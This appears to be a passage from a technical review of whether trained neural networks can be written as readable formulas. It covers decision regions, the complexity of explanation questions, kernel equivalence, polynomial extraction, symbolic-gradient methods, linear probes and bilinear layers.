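A third approach is to draw the boundary. *SplineCam* (2023) computes the exact regions and decision boundary of a network with piecewise linear units, usually on a two-dimensional slice of the input space. It works on large networks and can find inputs that are provably on the boundary.

Hanin and Rolnick count regions exactly by starting with a single region and adding the hidden units one at a time, from the first layer to the last. Within each existing region, the new unit's weighted sum is a known linear function. If it has the same sign at all of the region's corners, the region stays whole. Otherwise the unit cuts the region in two.

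For a network with two inputs, the picture shows everything in the chosen window. For images of 784 pixels, a typical slice is the plane through three training images, and each of its two coordinates is a mixture of hundreds of pixels. The boundary may look completely different on a nearby parallel plane. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) lists extending the method efficiently to higher-dimensional slices as future work, but a person couldn't view a ten-dimensional slice directly.

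### Different weights, same network

Interpreting the weights directly instead of the regions is also hard, because many different sets of weights give the same function. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the function unchanged. A layer of 20 units can be arranged in 20! ways, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸.

ReLU units also allow rescaling, because max(0, ct) = c max(0, t) for any positive c. The diamond network would compute the same function with ½ max(0, 2x₁) or 100 max(0, 0.01x₁) in place of max(0, x₁). So the size of a single weight means little without the other weights on the same path. Hanin and Rolnick give a version for whole networks, in which multiplying every weight by c has the same effect on the regions as dividing the biases in layer k by cᵏ.

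Squaring units have similar symmetries, since (−t)² = t² and (ct)² = c²t². But multiplying out the network gives the same list of coefficients for every equivalent set of weights, so two trained copies can be compared term by term. A list of regions and their linear functions would allow the same comparison for a ReLU network, but it is usually far too long. Comparing the raw weights of two retrained networks is a poor test of stability, because the weights can differ greatly even if the classifiers are identical.

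### How hard it is to answer simple questions

A user who can't read the formula might still want answers to specific questions. Barceló and colleagues studied how much computation such answers take when every input is 0 or 1. Their questions include:

- Minimum change: can changing at most k inputs change the predicted class?
- Sufficient reason: are there k input values that guarantee the predicted class, whatever the other inputs are?
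- Counting: if some inputs are fixed, how many combinations of the others give class +1?

The table shows their results for decision diagrams (a generalisation of decision trees), linear classifiers and ReLU networks. "Fast" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear classifiers | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | fast | fast | NP-complete |
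| Sufficient reason of size k | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a proposed reason | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| Counting | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

All known methods for NP-complete and coNP-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case. Researchers believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still, because even checking a proposed answer is hard. The results mostly support the common view that networks are less interpretable than linear models or trees, but counting is as hard for a linear classifier as for a network. Using a finer measure of difficulty, Barceló and colleagues prove that some questions are harder for deep networks than for shallow ones.

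Later results have mostly been more discouraging. In *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) review how hard it is to find counterfactuals, changes to an input that would alter the prediction, and prove that under certain assumptions they are hard even to approximate. Other research requires a reason only to make the prediction likely, not to guarantee it. According to *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), finding such reasons is also hard for neural networks and tree ensembles.

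These are worst-case results, so a particular network may be easy to analyse. For example, if a network has 20 yes-or-no inputs, a computer can try all 1,048,576 combinations. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that computational difficulty is the right definition of interpretability.

Quadratic rules can be just as hard to analyse in this sense, so the results don't favour polynomials either. Suppose we divide a set of people, some of whom are friends, into two groups by giving each person a 0 or a 1. For friends i and j, the expression xᵢ + xⱼ − 2xᵢxⱼ is 1 if they are in different groups and 0 if they are in the same group. Adding this expression over all pairs of friends and subtracting k − ½ gives a quadratic f that is positive exactly when at least k pairs are split. If everyone starts in one group, finding out whether any change flips the class means solving the maximum-cut problem,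 which is NP-complete. So a doctor could have a quadratic SVM's complete formula and still find it hard to compute the smallest change that would alter a prediction.

Interactions between inputs seem to cause the difficulty. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) studies neural additive models, which sum the outputs of small networks that each take only some of the inputs. If each small network takes one input, finding a smallest sufficient reason requires a number of solver calls proportional to the number of inputs. The problem becomes as hard in the worst case as for a general network once the small networks can combine inputs, even if only a small, fixed number of them.

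### Are neural networks kernel machines?

Pedro Domingos's *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020) seems to show that trained networks can also be written in kernel form, and argues that this form "greatly enhances the interpretability of deep network weights". If a trained network is a weighted sum of kernels, perhaps an analyst could expand it as they would an SVM.

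The derivation starts from gradient descent, which repeatedly moves all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the training loss fastest. Let g(x) be the list of numbers that show how much f(x) changes when each weight increases slightly. The tangent kernel is the inner product of two such lists:

Kₜ(x, z) = g(x)·g(z)

It is large when changing the weights to raise f(x) also raises f(z). The subscript t stands for the moment in training, because g changes as the weights do. With infinitely small steps, the chain rule gives the rate of change of the output:

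df(x)/dt = −(1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(t) Kₜ(xᵢ, x)

Here N is the number of training points and ℓᵢ(t) is the slope of the loss at point i, which for squared error is the current prediction minus the target. Adding up the changes over the whole of training gives

f(x) = f₀(x) − (1/N) Σᵢ ∫ ℓᵢ(t) Kₜ(xᵢ, x) dt

where f₀ is the network before training. Domingos defines the path kernel K as the integral of Kₜ over training and rewrites the result as

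f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ(x) K(xᵢ, x) + b(x)

For a linear model f(x) = w·x, the list g(x) is x, so Kₜ is the linear kernel throughout training. The coefficients aᵢ are constants, and b is zero if the weights start at zero. In general, however, aᵢ and b depend on x, as Domingos acknowledges in a remark. An SVM's dual coefficients are fixed numbers, so an analyst can collect like terms.

Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find this dependence hard to interpret and prefer the version with the integral. They observe that the network's rate of change at each moment is exactly a kernel machine. They also derive a version for finite training steps, with an error term that grows with the squares of the step sizes. In simple experiments, the kernel helped them understand the network's predictions, but it was less useful when a network had to recover a shape from its outline.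 *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine* (2021) also warns that Domingos's form can be much more complex than a typical kernel machine. It proves an equivalence with SVMs only in the limit of infinitely wide networks.

Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) make the strongest criticism in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*. They measured the effect of real training steps and found significant errors in the earlier approximations. They also object that Domingos's result is a sum of many kernel machines, with no single kernel to analyse. Their version is exact for finite steps, and for classifiers trained with the usual cross-entropy loss they reduce it to one kernel with constant coefficients. It requires the untrained network to give the same output for every input, which they arrange by setting the last layer's weights to zero. Their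 kernel also treats a training point differently from a new input with the same values.

*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) extends the theorem to learning rates that change during training. But none of these versions yields a finite polynomial for a network that isn't one already. The kernel form and the network are the same function, so if the kernel expanded into finitely many polynomial terms with constant coefficients, the network would be a polynomial too. For a single ReLU unit max(0, w·x), the tangent kernel for inputs x and z is x·z when the unit is on for both and 0 otherwise. These conditions are the same case distinctions as before, and they shift as w changes during training.

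The kernel form is also much longer than the network. For a network with 11,301 weights and biases and 10,000 training steps, an analyst would have to store 113 million numbers for the path, along with the training data. Each prediction would then require comparing the new input with every training point at every step.

### Kernel machines can be unreadable too

Much of this also applies to kernel machines. A polynomial kernel of degree 1,024 on ten inputs allows the same 3.7 × 10²³ monomials as ten squaring layers, and a Gaussian SVM has no polynomial rule. The diamond network, however, has a readable rule, |x₁| + |x₂| − 1, although it isn't a polynomial.

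An analyst can compute one coefficient of a polynomial-kernel SVM without expanding the rest of the polynomial. Even at degree 10, the coefficient of x₁x₂ is a single weighted sum over the support vectors. A ReLU network has no such coefficient because its formula is linear within each region of the input space. Any interaction between x₁ and x₂ comes from how that formula changes between regions.

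## Can a formula be recovered from a network after training?

Most trained networks have no exact formula that a person could read, so any readable formula has some limitation. It may only approximate the network's output. It may give the quantity the network uses to separate the classes, but not the output itself. Or it may be exact but use values from inside the network instead of the measured variables.

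### A polynomial for each layer

The Taylor series of a smooth function is the power series that matches the function and all its derivatives at one point. For tanh, an S-shaped function often used in hidden units, the series around 0 begins

tanh(t) = t − t³/3 + 2t⁵/15 − …

Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues (2021), in *NN2Poly*, use such series to turn a trained network into a polynomial, one layer at a time. Take a unit that computes tanh(0.6x₁ + 0.4x₂). Keeping the terms up to degree 3 and multiplying out gives

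0.6x₁ + 0.4x₂ − 0.072x₁³ − 0.144x₁²x₂ − 0.096x₁x₂² − 0.021x₂³

Each unit in the next layer takes a weighted sum of polynomials like this one. The sum is again a polynomial, so the same step applies to it. With cubic series, the degree triples at every layer, and four hidden layers give degree 3⁴ = 81. Morala and colleagues therefore drop every term above a chosen degree, such as 3, at each layer. They found that the coefficients of higher-degree terms tend to be close to zero. The method needs smooth hidden units, so it doesn't apply directly to ReLUs, which have a corner at 0.

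The series is accurate only near 0. At t = 0.5, the cubic version gives 0.458 and the true value is 0.462. At t = 2, it gives −0.667 instead of 0.964, and adding the next term increases the error, giving 3.6. The full series converges only when |t| is below π/2, about 1.57.

To keep the weighted sums small, Morala and colleagues scale the inputs to between −1 and 1 and constrain training so that the absolute values of each hidden unit's weights and bias add up to 1. Each weighted sum then stays between −1 and 1, and tanh keeps the outputs in that range for the next layer, but the network learns more slowly.

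One test used 500 points generated from 4x₁ − 3x₂x₃ with a little noise to train two networks, one constrained and one unconstrained, each with three hidden layers of 100 tanh units. The polynomial closely matched the constrained network's predictions but not the unconstrained one's. In the average of the polynomials from ten constrained networks, the two largest coefficients belonged to x₂x₃ and x₁, the two terms in the original formula.

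A close match between the polynomial and the network does not mean that the network has learned the data well. In a second set of tests with quadratic data, the polynomials very accurately matched networks with sigmoid or softplus units (softplus is a smoothed ReLU), but many of those networks had learned the data poorly.

### Small errors and flipped classes

An approximation error of size e can flip the class wherever |f| is below e, just as dropping terms from a polynomial can. Take the one-unit network f(x) = tanh(x) − 0.5 and its cubic approximation p(x) = x − x³/3 − 0.5. For x between −1 and 1, the error is at most 0.095. The network's boundary is at 0.549 and the polynomial's is at 0.558, so they assign different classes between those two points. Outside that range, the polynomial falls below zero again at x = 1.384 and predicts class −1 for every larger x, where the network predicts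 +1.

Morala and colleagues measured this kind of disagreement on Covertype, a data set of forest plots with 54 variables and seven forest types. The network has one output per type, so the method gives seven polynomials. The network predicts the type with the highest output.

| Highest degree | Terms per polynomial | Same class as the network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 99.3% |
| 2 | 1,540 | 99.3% |
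| 3 | 29,260 | 95.3% |

The cubic polynomials did worst. Morala and colleagues explain that a longer series is accurate over a wider range, but its error grows faster outside that range. The linear version's success shows that the network was itself almost linear, and the network got only 71.7% of the true forest types right. The weight constraint favours nearly linear networks because it keeps tanh units near 0, where they are nearly straight.

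The sign of a single coefficient in these seven polynomials means little until it is compared with the same coefficient for the other types, because adding the same function to all seven outputs changes no prediction. Morala and colleagues treat the negative coefficient of elevation in the aspen polynomial as evidence that the network hadn't learned that type properly. The network never predicted aspen, but the negative coefficient alone is weak evidence of poor learning.

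### A quantity behind an unknown function

Class labels show only which side of the boundary each training point is on. A network that separates the classes by a quantity g(x) can therefore output almost any rising or falling function of g. Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, writes such a classifier as

F(x) = sigmoid(φ(g(x)))

where g has a short formula and φ is an unknown invertible function. Without the sigmoid, the decision function is f = φ(g). If g = x₁² + 2x₂² and the boundary is g = 1, f could be g − 1, g³ − 1 or something with no short formula at all. This is a narrower freedom than multiplying f by any positive function, because f still takes one value wherever g does. But it is enough to defeat a search that fits formulas to the output values, since the search would have to reproduce φ as well.

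The gradient of a function lists how fast it changes with each input. By the chain rule,

∇f(x) = φ′(g(x)) ∇g(x)

At any one point, φ′ is a single number, so it changes the gradient's length but not its direction, unless φ is decreasing. In that case, the direction reverses and the search finds −g. Dividing each gradient by its length removes every other effect of φ. For example, at (1, 1), the gradient of x₁² + 2x₂² is (2, 4), and the gradient of its cube is (54, 108). Both become (0.447, 0.894) when scaled to length 1.

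Wetzel also argues the converse, that if f and g have the same normalised gradients everywhere, then f = φ(g) for some invertible φ. The proof adds up the changes in f along a curve between two points. Each small change in f is φ′ times the change in g, so the total is an integral over g, which defines φ.

This step assumes that φ′ depends only on g, which can fail when the points with a given value of g form separate pieces. For example, let g = x₁x₂ on the square from −2 to 2, and let f = g + g² where both inputs are negative and f = g elsewhere. The normalised gradients of f and g agree everywhere, but f is 1 at (1, 1) and 2 at (−1, −1), although g is 1 at both. So no φ satisfies f = φ(g), even though the square satisfies Wetzel's conditions on the data region. A user can check for this by plotting the network's output against the recovered formula. If the points don't fall on a single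 curve, the formula leaves out something the output depends on.

### The search and its results

The method has four steps:

1. Train a network with a sigmoid output, then remove the sigmoid to get f.
2. Keep the data points where the network's probability lies between 0.0001 and 0.9999. Compute the gradient of f at each and scale it to length 1.
3. Search for a formula whose own normalised gradients are as close as possible to these. Wetzel adapted PySR, a symbolic regression program that repeatedly alters and recombines candidate formulas and keeps the better ones.
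4. Choose a formula from the resulting list, which runs from short and inaccurate to long and accurate. Then fit its threshold separately, because gradients contain no information about constants.

Wetzel tested this on six known rules. For each, he sampled 10,000 points, added 1% noise and trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. He used a smoother variant of the ReLU, because the sudden changes in a ReLU network's gradients disturb the search. The formulas could contain the four arithmetic operations, sine and the exponential function. For comparison, he ran direct symbolic classification, which searches for a formula that fits the labels without using a network.

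| | Rule behind the labels | Formula from gradients | Direct search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁² + 2x₂² = 1 | x₁² + 2x₂² | found |
| 2 | x₁² + 3x₁x₂ + 2x₂² = 5 | −0.712x₁ + x₂ | not found |
| 3 | x₁² + sin(x₂ + x₃) = 1 | x₁² + sin(x₂ + x₃) | found |
| 4 | exp(x₁ − x₂) − πx₃ = 1 | exp(x₁ − x₂) − 3.125x₃, after rescaling | found |
| 5 | x₁ exp(−½(x₂² + x₃²)) = 1/5 | x₁ exp(−0.479(x₂² + x₃²)) | not found |
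| 6 | x₁x₂ / [(x₃ − x₄)² + (x₅ − x₆)²] = 1 | x₁x₂ − [(x₃ − x₄)² + (x₅ − x₆)²] | not found |

By Wetzel's count, the gradients gave the exact form of four rules and good approximations of the other two, while the direct search found three. He suggests that the direct search learns only from points that violate the boundary, whereas the gradients provide a target at every point. The direct search also has to use part of its formula to represent the threshold.

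Six rules are too few to show how often the method works, and it can be hard to choose the right formula from the list without already knowing the answer. Wetzel notes that the right formula is often where accuracy improves most sharply, but in experiment 5 it was in a part of the list where accuracy barely changed. The method also doesn't work when there is only one input, because every normalised gradient is then +1 or −1.

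### Experiments 2 and 6, checked by hand

Wetzel writes that experiment 6 failed to learn the division and probably found a Taylor approximation. The formula is still exactly right as a classifier. The denominator is positive wherever the ratio is defined, so the ratio is above 1 exactly when x₁x₂ − [(x₃ − x₄)² + (x₅ − x₆)²] is above 0. This expression expands to a quadratic polynomial with seven terms, which is arguably a better rule to give a reader than the original ratio.

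However, the difference is not a function of the ratio. At points where the ratio is 2, the difference equals the denominator, which varies from point to point. So either the network's output was closer to the difference at points away from the boundary, or the search returned a simpler formula with a worse fit. Both formulas give the same classes, so comparing labels can't show which happened, but comparing each formula's gradients with the network's could.

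Experiment 2 has the opposite problem. The search returned a linear formula, −0.712x₁ + x₂. Wetzel divided it by 0.712 and squared it by hand, and reports the result as x₁² + 2.81x₁x₂ + 1.97x₂², close to the true rule. But squaring the printed formula gives

(−0.712x₁ + x₂)² / 0.712² = x₁² − 2.81x₁x₂ + 1.97x₂²

with a negative cross term. The minus sign in the linear formula is probably a misprint. The true rule's gradient is (2x₁ + 3x₂, 3x₁ + 4x₂), and for positive inputs its first part is between 0.67 and 0.75 times its second. That fits 0.712x₁ + x₂ very well.

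Even with the sign corrected, the squaring step is doubtful. If the linear formula takes both positive and negative values, squaring it isn't invertible, so the theory doesn't cover that step. If all the inputs are positive, squaring is unnecessary, because 0.712x₁ + x₂ with a threshold of about 1.59 already gives nearly the right boundary. An analyst who didn't know the true rule would have had no reason to square the formula.

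### Copying a network's outputs

A simpler approach is to use symbolic regression to find a formula that reproduces the network's predictions, but the formula can omit quantities the network uses. In Wetzel's seventh experiment, the network could separate the classes using either x₁x₂ or x₃x₄. The gradient method found that it used the sum x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, whereas symbolic regression on its outputs gave a formula containing only x₁x₂.

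On data like the training set, the copy can agree with the network on nearly every input. Suppose that both have a threshold of zero and that a new input has x₁x₂ = 1 and x₃x₄ = −3. The copy gives 1 and the network's rule gives −2, so they predict different classes. The gradients reveal this difference because they measure how the output would change if x₃ changed alone, even if it never does in the data. Copying could probably reveal it too if the analyst also had the network label inputs on which the two products disagree.

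A copied formula also needs checking as a piece of algebra. *Explaining Deep Network Classification of Matrices* reports a formula for a network that recognises monotone matrices, whose inverses have no negative entries. *Explaining Deep Network Classification of Matrices* (2025) fitted the formula to the network's labels on 1,000 matrices, with |c₀| standing for the size of the determinant:

p = 0.9720 + 0.0331 / (1.5541 − |c₀|)

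The paper interprets this as "monotone when |c₀| is below about 1.59". But p is negative only between 1.554 and 1.588 and positive again above that, so the printed formula classifies a matrix with |c₀| = 3 as monotone, an error that substituting a few values would have revealed.

Recovering a formula also gets harder as the rule gets more complicated. *On the Limits of Interpretable Machine Learning in Quintic Root Classification* (2026), which classifies polynomials by their roots, found that symbolic regression with a fixed search budget struggled with anything beyond quadratic structure. Neural networks reached over 84% on the same kind of problem. A larger search budget might raise that limit for symbolic regression.

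### Formulas for parts of larger networks

Much of the newer work fits formulas to one part of a network, or uses quantities that experts have already chosen. *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers* (2025) takes the second approach with ParticleNet, a network that decides whether a spray of particles came from a quark or a gluon. The paper approximates the network's output with formulas that use known physical quantities instead of the raw measurements. This makes the formulas much shorter, but they can only contain quantities the physicists chose.

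Cybiński, van Zwol and colleagues (2026), in *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter*, trained networks on snapshots of real arrays of up to 64 atoms that each behave like a spin. Each branch of their network takes in spins from one small pattern, and training switches off unneeded branches. They could then write the decision boundary as a polynomial in averaged products of neighbouring spins. This polynomial matched every class prediction on three families of data unlike the training set, while a formula fitted to the network's full output did not carry over to those data. We would expect this from Wetzel's argument, because the full output includes φ and the boundary doesn't. However, recovering the polynomial depended a good deal on the network's design.

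In *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients*, Patel and Wetzel (2024) applied the gradient method to single units inside a network. They trained networks to tell whether two measurements belonged together, for example because they came from the same moving particle. A network can solve the particle task by computing a quantity that stays constant along the particle's path, such as its energy. For a particle with energy ½v² + ½x² + exp(x + 1), the search returned v² + x² + exp(x + 1.684), which is very close to twice the true energy, v² + x² + exp(x + 1.693).

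In Patel and Wetzel's tests on matrices, the networks learned the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) when either the trace or the determinant would have worked. They recovered the determinant only after holding the trace constant in the training data. So a recovered formula shows which quantity the network used, but other quantities may explain the data equally well. The largest case had 16 inputs, and the method misses any quantity that is spread over several units.

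*SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) automates fitting a formula to any component of a network. It records the component's inputs and outputs, runs PySR on them and can replace the component with the resulting formula. In networks trained on moving particles, where one component computes the force between each pair, it recovered all four force laws tested. Symbolic regression on the raw data failed. The network splits the problem into two smaller searches, so with N candidates for each part there are 2N formulas to try, compared with N² for the combined rule.

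The same software can replace layers in a language model. When Tan and colleagues replaced one to seven layers, the model ran 2–19% faster but predicted text less well. Compressing the layers' values without fitting any formula worsened its predictions almost as much, so most of the loss came from the compression. The formulas' inputs are compressed mixtures of hidden values, so readers can't learn from even a short formula how the model responds to particular words.

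Tan and colleagues also describe an earlier study of networks that predicted planetary motion accurately. Symbolic regression on the predictions gave different force laws for different samples, and none was Newton's. If the formula changes with the sample, the network may have no single short rule to recover.

### Linear rules in a hidden layer

The third approach leaves the input variables behind. If h(x) is the list of values in some hidden layer, an analyst can train a linear classifier on them:

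p(x) = w·h(x) + b

This is a linear probe. Its rule is explicit and exact in terms of h, but h is the output of earlier layers and is usually as hard to write out as f. The diamond network is an exception, because each of its four hidden values is a simple function of one input.

Probes usually test whether a layer contains some piece of information. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Bürger and colleagues, who predicted whether statements were true from the hidden values in layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a small language model. With some preprocessing, their classifier reached 94% accuracy on clear-cut test statements. But accuracy on one kind of statement may not carry over to others. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Levinstein and Herrmann found that earlier truth probes failed on simple changes such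 as negation, so those probes may have detected something that only correlated with truth in the training data.

Some information isn't arranged linearly. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) tested whether probes could predict a language model's success before it answered. Linear probes mostly did about as well as probes with a hidden layer. When GPT-OSS-20B reasoned at length, however, the linear probe scored 0.64 and the nonlinear one 0.76, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Sparse autoencoders are a more elaborate way of finding features, re-expressing hidden values as combinations of a few active features. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evidence that they do not consistently beat simple linear baselines in probing tasks.

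The most serious doubt about probes is that they can succeed on an untrained network. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) passed two known quantities through 256 random cosines and fed the results to a ReLU network. When the network had about 100 hidden units, a linear probe recovered both quantities almost perfectly, even though the network's weights were random. A linear rule can fit almost any smooth function if it has enough random nonlinear features, which is also why random Fourier features work. A successful probe may therefore be a kernel machine that the analyst has just trained, and provide little evidence of how the network organises its information.

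Predicting the hidden values from the two quantities separates the cases better than forward probing, which predicts the quantities from the hidden values. Kutluozen and colleagues measured how much of the variation in the hidden values the two quantities could explain. In networks with 1,024 hidden units, the share was 99% after training with a penalty on large weights, 78% after training without it, and about 20% with random weights. Forward probing was essentially perfect in all three. They also applied the reverse test and two related tests to six image networks, where the results were better than a random network would give but far from those of the trained, penalised network. A low score doesn't prove that the information is missing, because the tests are linear and a network may encode a quantity along a curve.

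None of these tests shows that the network uses the direction a probe has found. To test this, researchers change the hidden values along the direction and see whether the output changes. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* describes one such method, inference-time intervention, which trains a probe on each of many small components of a language model and then shifts the values in the components whose probes were most accurate.

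In principle, an analyst could also use Wetzel's gradients to write a probe's output in terms of the original inputs, because the method works for any single unit. This might be practical for a network with a few measured variables, but a language model's inputs are words, which, like the letters of DNA, have no numerical values of their own to put into a polynomial.

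## Can a neural network be built so that its rule is a polynomial?

A network built only from operations that turn polynomials into polynomials computes a polynomial, so its formula doesn't have to be recovered after training. Squaring units and bilinear layers are both such operations. Bilinear layers have attracted more interest recently because they are similar to a layer that many current language models use.

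### The bilinear layer

Each hidden unit of a bilinear layer computes two weighted sums of the inputs and multiplies them:

(w·x)(v·x) = xᵀ(wvᵀ)x

Here wvᵀ is the table of all products wⱼvₖ. Since xⱼxₖ and xₖxⱼ are the same, only the average of the entries for (j, k) and (k, j) matters, so B = ½(wvᵀ + vwᵀ) gives the same function. Take w = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1):

(x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) = x₁² − x₂²

Both rows of wvᵀ are (1, −1). The off-diagonal entries, −1 and 1, average to zero, so B has 1 and −1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

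An eigenvector of B is a direction that B only stretches or flips, and the stretching factor is its eigenvalue λ. A symmetric matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors e₁, e₂ and so on, each of length 1, and they turn the quadratic into a weighted sum of squares:

xᵀBx = λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + …

In the example, the eigenvectors are (1, 0) with eigenvalue 1 and (0, 1) with eigenvalue −1. The unit's output therefore rises with the size of x₁ and falls with the size of x₂, whatever their signs. For the XOR rule, the eigenvectors lie along the diagonals:

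−x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ − x₂)² − ¼(x₁ + x₂)²

The first square is larger when the inputs have different signs, and the second when they have the same sign.

A layer's output is a weighted sum of its hidden units, so the output's matrix, Q, is the same weighted sum of the units' B matrices. Appending a constant 1 to the inputs adds linear and constant terms. A network with one bilinear layer is then an exact quadratic, like an expanded quadratic SVM, and either can be interpreted using eigenvectors.

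However, eigenvectors depend on the units. If u = 10x₂ replaces x₂, the product x₁x₂ becomes x₁u/10. Its eigenvectors in the new variables are again the diagonals, but they now represent x₁ + 10x₂ and x₁ − 10x₂ instead of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Eigenvectors are also ambiguous when eigenvalues are equal. In the circle rule, every direction is an eigenvector, so no particular pair has special meaning.

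### Reading digits from the weights

The units problem is mild for images because all pixels share the same scale. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) trained networks with one bilinear layer on the MNIST handwritten digits. Most had no biases, so their score for each digit is a pure quadratic in 784 pixels, with 307,720 coefficients. That is too many to read, but each eigenvector of the coefficient matrix has one value per pixel and can be displayed as an image.

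For each digit, only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues were far from zero. The strongest positive eigenvectors for 5 respond to its top stroke in two positions, followed by its lower part. The negative ones respond to shapes that count against a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The top eigenvectors were also fairly stable between training runs, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones).

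The images also showed overfitting. Without regularisation, the eigenvectors put weight on stray pixels near the edge, and adding random noise to the training images removed most of that weight. But judging whether an eigenvector looks like a stroke is subjective, and it would be harder with 30 blood measurements, which have no spatial arrangement.

Pearce and colleagues tested the method on a task with a known answer, where the labels depended on whether an image resembled a particular handwritten 1 or its negative. They found one large eigenvalue, and its eigenvector showed the target image. This is encouraging, but the task suits the method, because a single eigenvector computes a squared inner product, which is large for both an image and its negative. The task came from a public challenge that used an ordinary network. The method can't analyse such a network, so they trained a bilinear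 one on the same task.

They also checked the eigenvectors by intervention. Adding a mask m to an image x changes a digit's score by

2mᵀQx + mᵀQm

so the weights alone are enough to design a mask that should raise it. Pearce and colleagues built masks that each activated one chosen eigenvector and as little as possible of the other leading ones. The masks reduced accuracy far more than randomly shuffled copies did, and pushed predictions towards the intended digit. In an unregularised network, it was enough to change edge pixels that are active in fewer than 1% of images. The formula already guarantees that the score will change, so what the experiment adds is evidence that the change is large enough to flip real images.

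### One layer of a language model

Pearce and colleagues next replaced the corresponding layers of small language models with bilinear ones, which raised the loss only slightly. They compared these with SwiGLU, a layer used in many current models that passes one of the two weighted sums through a curved function before multiplying. After equal amounts of training data, a model with about 30 million weights reached a loss of 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU. After equal training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336.

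The inputs of such a layer are hidden values, so they first used sparse autoencoders to find more meaningful features. One output feature, which they call "not-good", is active on words such as "not" and makes positive words more likely next. Its largest interactions multiply a negation feature by a negative-sentiment feature. If a and b are the strengths of the two, the product splits into

ab = ¼(a + b)² − ¼(a − b)²

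The squares cancel when only one feature is present, and the first square dominates when both are. The matrix for the not-good feature had this structure, with one large positive eigenvalue (0.62) and one large negative one (−0.66).

This evidence is weaker than that from the digit experiments. Pearce and colleagues say that they cherry-picked the example, and they checked it by correlation, without changing the hidden values. When the feature was active, the prediction from the two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's true value, which corresponds to 44% of the variance. Across many features in three models, most correlations exceeded 0.75. But the result depended heavily on the autoencoder: training one for 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while its reconstruction error hardly changed.

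*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) builds the polynomial into the autoencoder by making each feature a quadratic function of the hidden values. Autoencoders trained with different structural assumptions learned different features but found stable subspaces of the inputs. This suggests that the subspace is more trustworthy than the individual features within it.

### Factorised coefficients

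A bilinear layer stores a quadratic as products of weighted sums and never lists its coefficients. Among the earlier work that Pearce and colleagues cite are the deep polynomial networks of Grigorios Chrysos and colleagues (2021), which extend this idea to higher degrees. In one simple design of this kind, each hidden unit multiplies several weighted sums, and the output adds up the units:

f(x) = b + Σᵤ cᵤ (a₁ᵤ·x)(1 + a₂ᵤ·x)(1 + a₃ᵤ·x)(1 + a₄ᵤ·x)

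With 100 inputs and 20 units, this degree-4 polynomial has 8,021 weights, compared with 4,598,126 if every coefficient were chosen freely. Factorization machines use the same technique for low-degree interactions.

Bilinear units save parameters by tying the polynomial's coefficients together, so a given number of units cannot represent every polynomial. Each unit contributes at most one positive eigenvalue to Q. For the rule x₁² + … + x₁₀₀² − 1, Q has 100 positive eigenvalues, so the rule needs at least 100 units even though its formula is short. Conversely, a rule that needs only one unit can have a long formula, since the product of two dense weighted sums of 100 inputs expands into 5,050 monomials.

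Factorisation also hides cancellations. Both weighted sums in (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) contain both variables, but multiplying them out gives x₁² − x₂², which has no x₁x₂ interaction. Terms from different units can also cancel, so inspecting only the largest unit may be misleading.

### The Polynomial Perceptron

*Polynomial Perceptrons for Compact, Robust, and Interpretable Machine Learning Models* (Aldana-Bobadilla, Molina-Villegas and colleagues, 2026) instead gives every monomial up to a chosen degree its own weight. This is essentially the direct training on monomials that Chang and colleagues studied, but with gradient descent, a sigmoid output and a different loss in place of a linear SVM.

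The polynomial rules are exact and short enough to print. On an artificial two-class problem with two inputs, rules of degree 1 and 2 reached 88.5% and 87.8% accuracy. A degree-3 rule with ten coefficients reached 99.7%, the same accuracy as an ordinary network with 65 weights, while a Gaussian SVM reached 99.8%. On a problem with three overlapping classes, accuracy rose from 83.3% at degree 1 to 87.0% at degree 4, compared with 87.3% for the best ordinary network.

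Images are too large for a full expansion at higher degrees, so the researchers used only quadratics. They also tried dividing each image into patches and giving each patch its own quadratic. The table shows their results on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes.

| Model | Trained weights | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic in all pixels | 3,085,050 | 88.9% |
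| Quadratics on 4 separate patches | 78,062 | 92.7% |
| Quadratics on 9 overlapping patches | 175,627 | 94.1% |
| Ordinary network, 100 hidden units | 79,510 | 88.3% |
| Ordinary network, 224 hidden units | 178,090 | 89.1% |
| Smaller convolutional network | 50,186 | 90.4% |
| Larger convolutional network | 230,218 | 92.0% |

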